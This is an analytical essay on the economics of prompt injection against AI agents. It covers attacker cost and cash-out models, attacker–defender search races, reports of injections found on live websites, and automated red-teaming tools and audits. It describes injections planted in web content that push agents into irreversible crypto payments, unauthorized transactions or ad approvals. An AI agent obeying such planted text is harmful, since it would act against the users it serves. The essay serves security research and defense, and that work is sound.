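A working injection earns nothing by itself. To make money, the attacker also has to get it in front of an agent, take something of value, turn that into cash and avoid arrest. For one target, let p be the chance that the attack succeeds and V the value it takes. The attacker spends S on search and D on delivery whether or not the attack works, and M on cashing out if it does. J is the expected punishment, meaning the chance of arrest multiplied by what an arrest would cost the attacker. The attack pays on average if

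p × V > S + D + (p × M) + J

Rearranging this gives the smallest target worth attacking:

V > M + (S + D + J) / p

However cheap search becomes, a successful attack must still bring in more than it costs to cash out. A low success rate also multiplies the upfront cost of each success, because the attacker pays for the failed attempts too.

This condition applies only to attackers who want money. Spies, vandals and people who want to run up a company's bill may attack at a loss, and the Cline intruder doesn't seem to have tried to earn anything.

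### A hundredfold fall in the price of search

Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time and pays $200 to cash out each success, leaving aside delivery and punishment for now. If search costs $500 per target, a target must be worth at least $200 + $500 / 0.5, or $1,200, for the attacker to break even. If search costs $5, the minimum falls to $210. The table shows the attacker's average profit per target.

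| Value of the target | Search costs $500 | Search costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | −$525 | −$30 |
| $600 | −$300 | $195 |
| $50,000 | $24,400 | $24,895 |

The $150 target is safe at either search price, since cashing out would cost more than the target is worth. The $50,000 target was already attractive, and cheaper search raises the profit on it by only 2%. Only targets worth between $210 and $1,200 become profitable when search gets cheaper.

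The fall matters more when success is rare. If only 1% of attacks succeed, the minimum drops from $50,200 to $700. But the other costs also matter more at that success rate. If each attack carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, that adds $10 per attack and raises the minimum from $700 to $1,700. Making search free would then lower it only to $1,200.

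Cheaper search mostly helps attackers who need a new injection for each target. Attackers who reuse one injection gain almost nothing, because they already spread the search cost over many targets. Over 1,000 targets, a $500 search costs 50 cents per target and a $5 search costs half a cent. With a 50% success rate, the cheaper search lowers the break-even payoff per successful attack from $201 to $200.01.

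### Turning access into money

The $200 cash-out cost represents a step that for years seems to have limited online bank fraud more than the difficulty of stealing passwords did. A thief with a stolen password can order a transfer, but the bank can reverse it. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley describe how criminals get around this by recruiting "mules", who often don't know they are helping with a crime. The thief sends $100 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $10 and forwards $90 by a method that nobody can reverse. When the fraud comes to light, the bank takes the $100 back from the mule, who loses $90. In the United States, the victim usually loses nothing.

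Stolen passwords sold for about 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that money mules were scarcer than passwords. Phishers also avoided some of the richest targets. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. Fidelity managed $1.3 trillion, yet it and three other large investment firms together drew less than 1% of attacks. Florêncio and Herley think this is because getting money out of Fidelity was much harder. If cashing out is still the bottleneck, many cheap injections that only produced more bank logins would add little fraud.

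Hijacked computers were also worth little. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. If a hijacked agent sold for the same amount, attempts that cost a third of a cent each would be profitable once about 2% or 3% of them succeeded. Attempts that cost 50 cents each would lose money even if they all succeeded.

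This calculation changes when an agent can make irreversible payments. Cryptocurrency transfers are generally final, so a thief who hijacks an agent that has its own wallet doesn't need a money mule. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send such payments. The thief still has to spend the money without getting caught, but if that cost nothing, the minimum in the example would fall from $210 to $10.

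### Why most weak targets escape

In 2011 about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% of respondents reused passwords across accounts, yet available estimates suggest that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why so few users were harmed when so many were careless.

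Their answer is that an attacker who goes after a crowd earns the average, not the best case. Let pᵢ be the chance that user i falls for an attack, Gᵢ the gain from that user, f the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C(N) the cost of attacking N users. The expected profit is

(1 − f) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

An attack can work on some users and still lose money if the attacker can't tell in advance who they are. Suppose 1% of users have their dog's name as their bank password, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then gets into one account in a million. If the account holds $100 and 100 attackers try the same attack, each can expect $1 for every million people attacked.

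Florêncio and Herley also point out that an attack has to be more profitable than the alternatives. Researchers had found a way to defeat the PIN check on European bank cards, but thieves could use stolen American cards in Europe without a PIN, so they had little reason to use it. Similarly, criminals may ignore a working prompt injection as long as ordinary phishing earns more.

Careless users benefit when everyone else is careful, because the attack is no longer profitable and nobody runs it. They also benefit when they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough of them to be profitable. This second protection looks weaker for AI agents, because many companies build on the same few models and the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages also worked on six models it had not been trained against.

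Attackers can try to pick out profitable targets before attacking, but this is hard when such targets are rare. Let d be the share of targets that are profitable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that the attacker needs some visible sign that is about T/d times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. If 1 target in 10,000 is profitable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

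Cheap attacks help most here. If the total cost of an attack fell a hundredfold, only 1 attack in 2,000 would have to succeed for the attacker to break even, and the sign would need to be 5 times as common. If the cost fell another fivefold, the attacker could attack everyone instead of choosing targets.

### What automation changes in this argument

The 2011 argument depends on the cost of treating each victim individually. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that attackers who spend effort on each person reach far fewer people, so they must concentrate on unusually valuable ones. Wealth is so concentrated that, by Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Nearly everyone else is safe from a targeted attacker. A language model that can read a person's posts and write a tailored message for a few cents removes much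 of that protection.

Competition and fraud detection still limit an attacker's profit when research is automatic. Suppose a model could find every dog's name and every bank username instead of 1% of each. The attack would open 10,000 accounts per million people, holding $1 million in total. A single attacker could afford to spend up to $1 per person on research. With 100 attackers sharing the proceeds, each could afford only one cent per person, or a tenth of a cent if banks also stopped 90% of the fraud.

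Florêncio and Herley also treated the risk of arrest as negligible. Murphy and Stone (2025) disagree in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They think criminal penalties probably deter more attacks than costs alone would. They say intelligence agencies have identified many attackers by human habits, such as reusing malware or designing attacks in a recognizable way. Automated attacks might show fewer of those habits. Automation would then lower the expected punishment as well as the price of labor, though nobody in this debate has measured that effect.

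### The case for small targets

The best evidence that AI could make small targets worth attacking comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They studied AI attacks on ordinary software and data, not on agents, but the economics are similar. Criminals have traditionally chosen between attacking millions of people in the same way and attacking a few with great care. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will let them attack millions of people with great care.

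In one test, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three with serious flaws. The scan cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. If an extension with a serious flaw had nearly 1,000 users and the attack reached all of them, the attacker would need to make only about 9 cents from each to recover the $90. That excludes the work of ruling out 35 false alarms, building an attack and turning it into money.

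Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was not yet worthwhile. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for flaws of this type, so a flaw in an obscure extension would presumably earn much less. They expected falling prices to make the attack worthwhile, and noted that GPT-4o-mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch and better at finding passwords in a set of old emails. At a hundredth of the price, the scan would cost $2.70. All of these models are now old, so the 2025 conclusion is weak evidence of whether the attack is profitable today.

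Another test shows how the cash-out step can block a cheap attack. Claude used 11 clicks and 7 text entries on a bank's website to send $500 to a chosen account, and the model use cost about $3. But the real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would have stopped a thief.

These tests show that models could already do several steps that used to need a skilled person, but not that anyone could run the whole chain at a profit.

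Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. They cite a British government survey to show how common these companies are. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year. There are far more companies like this than trained attackers, so Murphy and Stone infer that skilled labor, not a shortage of weak targets, has limited the number of attacks. If AI replaces that labor, the number of attacks should rise.

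The survey shows that many companies are exposed. The predicted surge is an inference that assumes labor was the main limit. If the main limit was cashing out, as the history of money mules suggests, automating break-ins would have a smaller effect. AI might also help with cashing out, for instance by finding something in a victim's files worth more than a generic ransom, which is one of the possibilities Carlini and colleagues tested.

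Zhuo, Ding and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim in a February 2026 position paper, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost and need only a small success rate to profit. They model their attacker on the one in Carlini and colleagues' paper and cite that paper as evidence, so the two papers aren't independent. They also collect benchmark scores for AI hacking, but those measure skill rather than income.

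Their point about small success rates is right if every other cost is small. For the $600 target with a $200 cash-out cost, an attacker who pays a third of a cent per attempt breaks even with one success in about 120,000 attempts. If the defender keeps banning accounts and this adds 50 cents to the cost of each attempt, the attacker needs one success in about 800. An attack on a strong model might succeed once in 120,000 attempts but not once in 800.

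### What observers have seen

Most reports of injections in the wild count planted text or suspicious prompts. Planted text hijacks an agent only if the agent reads it and follows its instructions, and the victim loses money only if the attacker then takes something or causes damage.

Google's April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild* describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google looked for phrases typical of injections, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and had people review the results. The number of injections classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to keep agents away or attempts to promote a business. A small number aimed to steal data, and they looked more like experiments than serious crime. Google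 found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

A search for familiar phrases tends to miss the unusual wordings that automated attacks produce. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private email, where a targeted attack on a company's assistant would be more likely to appear. So the low sophistication that Google found may not be typical of other channels.

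The prominence of promotional injections makes economic sense. A business that gets an AI assistant to recommend it earns money through ordinary sales, so it doesn't need a separate way to turn the attack into cash, and it probably runs little risk of punishment. An injection that works only occasionally can still be worth the few minutes it takes to add to a web page.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, covers injections on live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 identified 22 ways of constructing the injected text, and one page contained 24 separate attempts. The goals included making unauthorized transactions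 and getting an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Getting an ad approved could pay well even without access to anyone's bank account, since the advertiser profits from whatever the ad sells.

The security company Check Point reported that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed (Check Point Research, *AI Security Report 2026*, 2026). The report treats length as a clue that a prompt is an indirect injection, because injections planted in content tend to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. A promotional page, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, has the headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold. That may be true, but the company measured length. Some of the longer prompts could be jailbreaks that users typed or pasted in, and an agent may have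 ignored any of them.

Criminals are clearly interested in attacking AI agents. In January, SecurityBrief US's *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (2026) reported Check Point's warning that early attacks on agents focused on extracting their instructions, getting around safety controls and exploiting their tools. By August, criminals were developing their own injection tools, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). This suggests that they expect such attacks to be profitable, though they may be wrong.

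None of these figures counts successful hijacks. The Cline case is very likely one, though it led to no known theft. Others probably went unnoticed, since a hijacked agent can still finish the user's task.

The figures also don't measure money lost, and any survey-based estimate of losses will need careful handling. Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* shows that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population the size of the adult United States. Such surveys are unreliable when losses are rare and concentrated in a few victims, as losses from hijacked agents probably are.

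### A comparison with ordinary software

Attackers have left most known weaknesses in ordinary software unused. Allodi and co-authors cite 2014 research that found web attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 recorded weaknesses, or 0.2%. This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that a usable weakness is often not worth using.

The low share of flaws that attackers use is less reassuring if AI makes flaws much cheaper to find. If the number of recorded flaws doubled to 100,000 and attackers still used 0.2% of them, they would be using 200 flaws instead of 100.

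If attackers were already using all the flaws they could handle, the number they used would stay at 100 and the share would halve. A steady share would therefore suggest that cheaper discovery leads to more attacks, although attackers might be switching to newer flaws without reaching more victims.

A similar share would be hard to calculate for AI agents. A software flaw usually gets its own entry in a public database, and a patch fixes it. A single weakness in an agent may let in thousands of differently worded injections, and it isn't obvious whether to count these as one flaw or thousands.

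## Does cheaper search favor attackers or defenders when both use it?

Developers can run the same search software as attackers, at the same price. A developer who finds an injection first can add it to the model's training before anyone uses it to steal. Cheaper search helps attackers find more vulnerabilities and defenders fix more of them. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many vulnerabilities an AI agent has, and these are hard to count.

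### A race to find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose cost ratio the first section used, also modeled the race to find flaws in ordinary software. In a simple version, a program has N flaws, the attacker and the defender each find n of them at random, and the defender repairs everything they find. The chance that the defender has also found any particular flaw is n/N, so the attacker can expect to be left with

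n × (1 − n/N)

unrepaired flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker has left if N = 100 | Attacker has left if N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 10,000 | | 9,900 |
| 500,000 | | 250,000 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them, which leaves the attacker few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which a defending army leaves gaps along its border until it is large enough to cover the whole length.

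If there are a million flaws, the defender's searching makes almost no difference to the attacker for a long time. When each side has found 10,000, the defender has removed only 100 of the flaws the attacker found.

The same formula gives the cost ratio. If the defender has found D of the N flaws, the attacker must find N / (N − D) to expect one that still works. Dividing D by that number gives a ratio of D × (1 − D/N). With 100 flaws, if the defender has found 50, the attacker needs to find only two, and the ratio is 25. If the defender has found 99, the attacker needs to find all 100, and the ratio drops to just under 1.

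These averages make the defender's position look better than it is. When each side has found 99 of 100 flaws, the defender has missed one, and there is a 99% chance the attacker has found it. An attacker who needs only one way in is hardly worse off than before, even though the expected number of usable flaws has fallen from 25 to 1. Against such an attacker, the defender gains little until they have found practically every flaw.

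### Does repair use up the supply?

Security researchers were arguing about the size of N long before language models. The usual argument for finding and patching flaws is that it leaves fewer for criminals. Rescorla looked for the resulting improvement in software quality in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, but could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, patching barely reduces the supply of flaws, and publishing a patch may mainly help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

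The argument depends on how often two people find the same flaw. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Rescorla (2004) argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect any break-ins. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in practice, people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla replied that the question was open and nobody had studied it enough.

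In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found signs that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was shrinking. Ozment and Stuart Schechter later analyzed more data and confirmed the decline, but found that it started later and was slower than first estimated. Rescorla's position fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the defender has found too small a share of the flaws to affect the attacker.

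AI provided a much larger test in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding software flaws than those available to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organizations with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the number the Chinese firms disclosed.

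Yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change detectably. Before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws exploited fell only because the total grew. The additional flaws scored no lower than earlier ones on a standard estimate of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, so looking harmless doesn't seem to be why attackers ignored them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return.

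The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, didn't fall either. The model predicts this when N is large, because the defender mostly repairs flaws that the attacker never found. But attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's zero-days before the program began, so a benefit could still appear later. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

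### How many flaws does an agent have?

If each wording of an injection counts as a separate flaw, N is practically unlimited for an agent. Blocking a million specific wordings would barely hinder an attacker whose software writes new ones for a fraction of a cent each.

The number is much smaller if we count techniques. Damianakis and Psounis's catalog lists 34, and their tests on one weak model suggest that a defender could find most of them. AutoPI's searches found 31 that worked, and its rivals found 28. If the developer had blocked everything AutoPI found, the formula predicts that an attacker with the rival tools would have 28 × (1 − 31/34), or about 2.5, techniques left, and the actual number was three.

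But three techniques are enough for an attacker. Blocking a technique is also much harder than finding it, and attackers often combine three. The 34 techniques form 5,984 combinations of three. If some of these work against a model that resists each technique separately, N is in the thousands again. So far, hardening has protected models against some unfamiliar attacks but not others.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee that more spending by both sides will eventually favor the defender. The table applies them to software flaws and injections.

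| Condition | Software flaws | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection at one point stops attacks there | A correct patch does this | Training makes a technique work less often, but rarely never |
| Enough spending can protect every point | Possible if new code doesn't add flaws too quickly | Not for every wording, perhaps for every technique |
| Lower spending leaves gaps | Yes | Yes |
| An attack that fails at every point achieves nothing | Yes | Yes |

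Where the first two conditions fail, an agent may be closer to another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's cases, a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, and the ship probably can't fire enough of them to block every path. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D, each defensive missile stops its target with probability P, and an unstopped missile hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

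Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Doubling both A and D doubles the number of hits, so growth on both sides always favors the attacker.

Filters on an agent work similarly. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, three independent filters check each one, and each filter catches 90%. On average, one attempt gets through. If search becomes ten times cheaper and the attacker makes 10,000 attempts, the defender has to run ten times as many checks, and an average of ten attempts still get through. Real filters tend to miss the same attacks, so even more would get through.

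Limits on an agent's actions fit the model of software flaws better, because a correct rule blocks a forbidden action however the attack is worded. A complicated company has many permissions to check, but that number doesn't grow when attackers get cheaper software.

### Using the attacker's tools and searching first

So far the two sides have searched independently, but a defender can run the attacker's own software. Let q be the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has also found and repaired. Of its n finds, the attacker has n × (1 − q) left. If each side finds 1,000 of a million flaws at random, q is 0.1% and the attacker has 999 left. If using similar tools raises q to 50%, the attacker has 500 left.

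Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might help the defender, because attackers and defenders using highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people do. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite possibility. AI models produce somewhat random results, so two sides searching the same program may find different flaws, and the defender could spend more and still miss the ones the attacker found.

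For agents, the overlap seems to depend heavily on whose software each side uses. GPT-5.6 held up well against the OpenAI attacker it had trained against, but not against one that outsiders built. A developer can easily test against published tools, but not against tools that attackers keep private.

The defender can also search before release. Suppose both sides start searching a new program at release and work at the same pace until each has found 50 of its 100 flaws. On average, the attacker finds 25 flaws that the defender misses and 25 that the defender also finds. The attacker finds about half of the shared flaws first, and can use those 12 or 13 until the defender finds them too. If the defender finishes searching before release, the attacker can use only the 25 that the defender missed.

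AI developers always have this head start on a new model. They can attack it in private for as long as they're willing to delay the release, with full access to its internal workings and no risk of a ban. But they can't test every agent that customers will later build on it, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw in Cline's setup.

A head start can also change where other people search. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in most other companies' code. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the launch caused the rest, companies without the model gained some attention from researchers who could no longer compete with it.

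### Finding outpaces fixing

The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Suppose they repair only a share r in time. The attacker then has

n × (1 − r × n/N)

flaws left. With 100 flaws and each side finding 99, the attacker has about 1 left if the defender repairs everything and about 50 if the defender repairs half. When r is below one half, the number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Cheaper search then never starts to favor the defender, however much of it the defender does.

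By 2025, finding flaws was already much faster than fixing them in many places. *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025) reports that on two benchmarks, BountyBench and CyberGym, AI models could find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars" and solve bug-bounty tasks worth "tens of thousands" of dollars. Hospitals took an average of 471 days to install a fix. Guo and colleagues explain that a company has to test a patch, resolve conflicts with its other software and install it everywhere, and that some old systems never get one. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

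The backlog has since grown. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The final share will probably be higher, because researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to prepare a fix, and a ledger can lag behind repairs.

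Mosk found no such slowdown at the Glasswing firms, which fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before. These firms are some of the richest technology companies and repair their own products, while many maintainers are volunteers who receive reports from strangers. Mosk's data also include only disclosed flaws, and companies usually don't disclose a flaw until they have a fix. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk estimates that access led to about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. At that rate, 13 firms would need almost two years to disclose 10,000 flaws, although more than 13 organizations may have found them. Mosk's figures could therefore miss a long queue of unfixed flaws.

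AI agents avoid some of these delays. When a provider runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model or add a filter for all its customers at once, without them installing anything. The provider can also learn from an attack on one customer and protect the others. That makes defense cheaper per customer, but because the customers share a model, one working injection may succeed against thousands of companies until the provider responds.

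Other agents are as hard to repair as ordinary software. A company that downloads an open model has to install the hardened version itself, and one that has tested its agent carefully may not want the provider to change the model it runs on. The provider also can't fix the permissions a customer gives its agent. Cline's delay came from triage rather than repair, and cheaper search slows triage by producing more reports.

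Retraining has a backlog too. A developer can add thousands of new injections to the training data at once, without writing a separate fix for each. But training on an attack doesn't reliably stop it, and the developer has to check that the new model hasn't become worse at its tasks or more vulnerable to other attacks.

### When the price falls for everyone

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If attacks followed the same trend, the estimated $340 it took to find a working injection for GPT-5.5 would drop to about $26 after one year and $2 after two. This applies only to attacks on GPT-5.5 itself, and by then most targets will presumably be running newer models.

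If attackers and defenders spent money only on computing, and needed as much of it as before, a 13-fold fall in its price would leave the ratio of their costs unchanged. In practice, both also pay for things that don't get cheaper as quickly. Suppose computing makes up 90% of an attacker's costs but only 20% of a defender's, because the defender mostly pays people to review reports and test repairs. The attacker's costs would then fall to 17% of their old level and the defender's to 82%, shifting the ratio almost fivefold in the attacker's favor.

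Cheaper computing can also favor the defender. An attacker who spends little on practice but a lot on accounts and money mules gains little from it. If computing is only 10% of that attacker's costs but 90% of the defender's, the ratio of their costs shifts more than fivefold in the defender's favor. Computing is also a large share of the cost of hardening a model, since paid model calls were probably most of the cost of SecPO's training attacks.

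Cheaper search also lets both sides search more for the same money, which moves them along Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Suppose a program has a million flaws and each side can afford to find 1,000 of them this year. The table shows what happens if the price of search falls 13-fold each year, budgets stay the same, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds.

| Year | Flaws each side can find | Attacker has left |
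|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 999 |
| After one year | 13,000 | 12,831 |
| After two years | 169,000 | 140,439 |
| After three years | All 1,000,000 | 0 |

The attacker's position improves greatly for two years and then collapses. Even a very large supply of flaws might therefore run out sooner than it seems, if prices keep falling this fast. But the last rows are optimistic, because they depend on the rarest flaws being as easy to find as the first ones, nobody adding new flaws, and the defender being able to repair hundreds of thousands a year. If people have to check each repair, the defender would run out of staff long before fixing all the flaws.

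Even unlimited search might not produce the collapse for prompt injections, because new tools and new model versions can introduce new weaknesses. But developers can use cheaper search to find which techniques still work, then limit the actions those techniques would exploit.

### Where the experts disagree

Guo and colleagues expect AI to favor attackers in the short term, because defensive tools can help attackers too and attackers can tolerate mistakes that defenders can't. Attackers lose little when an attack fails, while a faulty patch can break a hospital's software. In their simple economic model, the chance that an attack succeeds depends on what each side spends. They assume that an extra dollar from the attacker raises that chance more than an extra dollar from the defender lowers it, so more attacks succeed when both sides increase their spending equally. This assumption matches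 the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but Guo and colleagues present no measurements to support it. In the longer run, they think the balance could shift toward defenders, who may get early access to new models and use AI to write patches and prove programs secure.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. Yet more than eight in ten also thought AI would very likely improve every kind of cyber defense the survey asked about. The two answers are compatible if, as the institute concluded, the bottleneck is "deploying cyber defense at scale, not the technology itself". These are opinions, though, and most respondents gave them before anyone could measure the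 effects of Glasswing.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers finds that AI has so far mostly benefited defenders, who could use it to respond to new threats quickly and at a large scale, but he warns that future models could favor attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that AI could overturn the attacker's long-standing advantage on the internet. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the essay when they discuss whether defenders might one day find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

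*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that there is no single answer for cyberattacks as a whole. The disagreement over which side benefits is partly about timing and partly about whether defenders can fix vulnerabilities as fast as they are found, and both vary from one defender to another.

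These arguments are mainly about ordinary software and don't all apply equally to agents. Slow patching is a strong reason to expect attackers to benefit when the target is a hospital's old computers, but a weak one when a provider can update a hosted model in a day. Attackers' ability to keep trying matters more against agents, because a hardened model may still fail when an attack is reworded, while a patched software flaw stays fixed.

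## Do low costs let outsiders audit agents?

Most published security figures for the leading models come from the companies that make them. Attacks that cost a few dollars let universities, journalists and customers check those figures in part, by showing that an agent has a weakness. Low costs help less with comparing products, and they aren't enough to certify that an agent is secure. To do that, an auditor also needs permission, information and someone who will act on the findings.

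### Three cheap audits

AutoPI is the best example of cheap outside testing. Damianakis and Psounis, of the University of Southern California, wrote its core in about 2,100 lines of code. They ran the attacking model on a few of their own servers, reached Claude Haiku 5.5 through Anthropic's public interface, and released the code and the attacks. Their attacks succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, which is a real finding about a commercial model. But the emails and bank accounts in those scenarios were simulated, so the finding doesn't cover any product built on Haiku.

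The often-quoted price of $1 per audit comes from a different kind of test. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and a customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate fine-tuned models and score their risk from 0 to 10. The average audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job.

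For $1, the auditing agent could read the training examples and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It caught 20.3% of the harmful cases at a threshold where 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm. The better-known detection rate of 56.2% comes from an auditor that had more tools and cost more. Both auditors read the customer's training data, which the AI company has but an outsider normally doesn't. The $1 is therefore what an AI company might pay to check its own customers.

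In the third example, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that software made by their employer, Dreadnode, cuts red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) from weeks to hours. They described their goals in plain language, and an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours. These were jailbreaks, not attacks on an agent. They measured the three hours, but not the "weeks", because nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. They also say that a full assessment would take days.

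The reported success rate of 85% looks too high. It counts 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks, but the same table lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Removing the 152 low-severity findings leaves 421, exactly the number of full and partial successes. The 85% therefore seems to include 152 refusals, and only 59.5% of the attacks fully succeeded. The same model also wrote and judged the attacks.

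There is also free software for testing whole agents. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from the Chinese company Tencent. It attacks a running agent through ordinary conversation and can also scan for known flaws in the servers and tools the agent depends on.

### What outsiders can afford and what they can download

Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Their tests on Haiku took about 117,000 runs. If a run on a top model costs 10 cents, the same tests would cost about $11,700.

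Most of that money would go toward comparing attackers. AutoPI's shortest search, which tries each technique in its catalog once, took about 11,400 runs on Haiku and broke five scenarios. On a top model, this search would cost about $1,100 at the same price. Many university groups could afford that, though they might find nothing.

For outsiders, the strongest attack software is harder to get than the money for an audit. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, nobody can rerun most adaptive attackers on a new model, because their creators keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. The Google DeepMind researchers name Meta's Prompt Siren as the only exception, but Damianakis and Psounis ran three others. They found no public code, however, for OpenAI's GPT-Red, for ASPIRE, or for the search that defeated most of twelve published defenses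 in 2025.

Outsiders therefore can't repeat some of the most important tests, such as OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red. They can try a different attacker, as Yin, Jin and colleagues did, but a different result doesn't show whether OpenAI's figure is right.

The public tools can also miss many vulnerabilities. In Google DeepMind's test on Gemini 3.6 Flash, Prompt Siren broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while DeepMind's own attacker broke 6.

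### Testing the model or the product

In that test, Google DeepMind left on the protections that customers get through its cloud service, and the open model GLM-5.3 broke 7.5% of scenarios within 25 attempts when attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the rest of the study, the researchers turned the protections off, and the same attacker broke about 89% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios and different kinds of goal, so the protections may explain only part of the gap. Still, someone choosing a product would learn little about it from the 89% figure.

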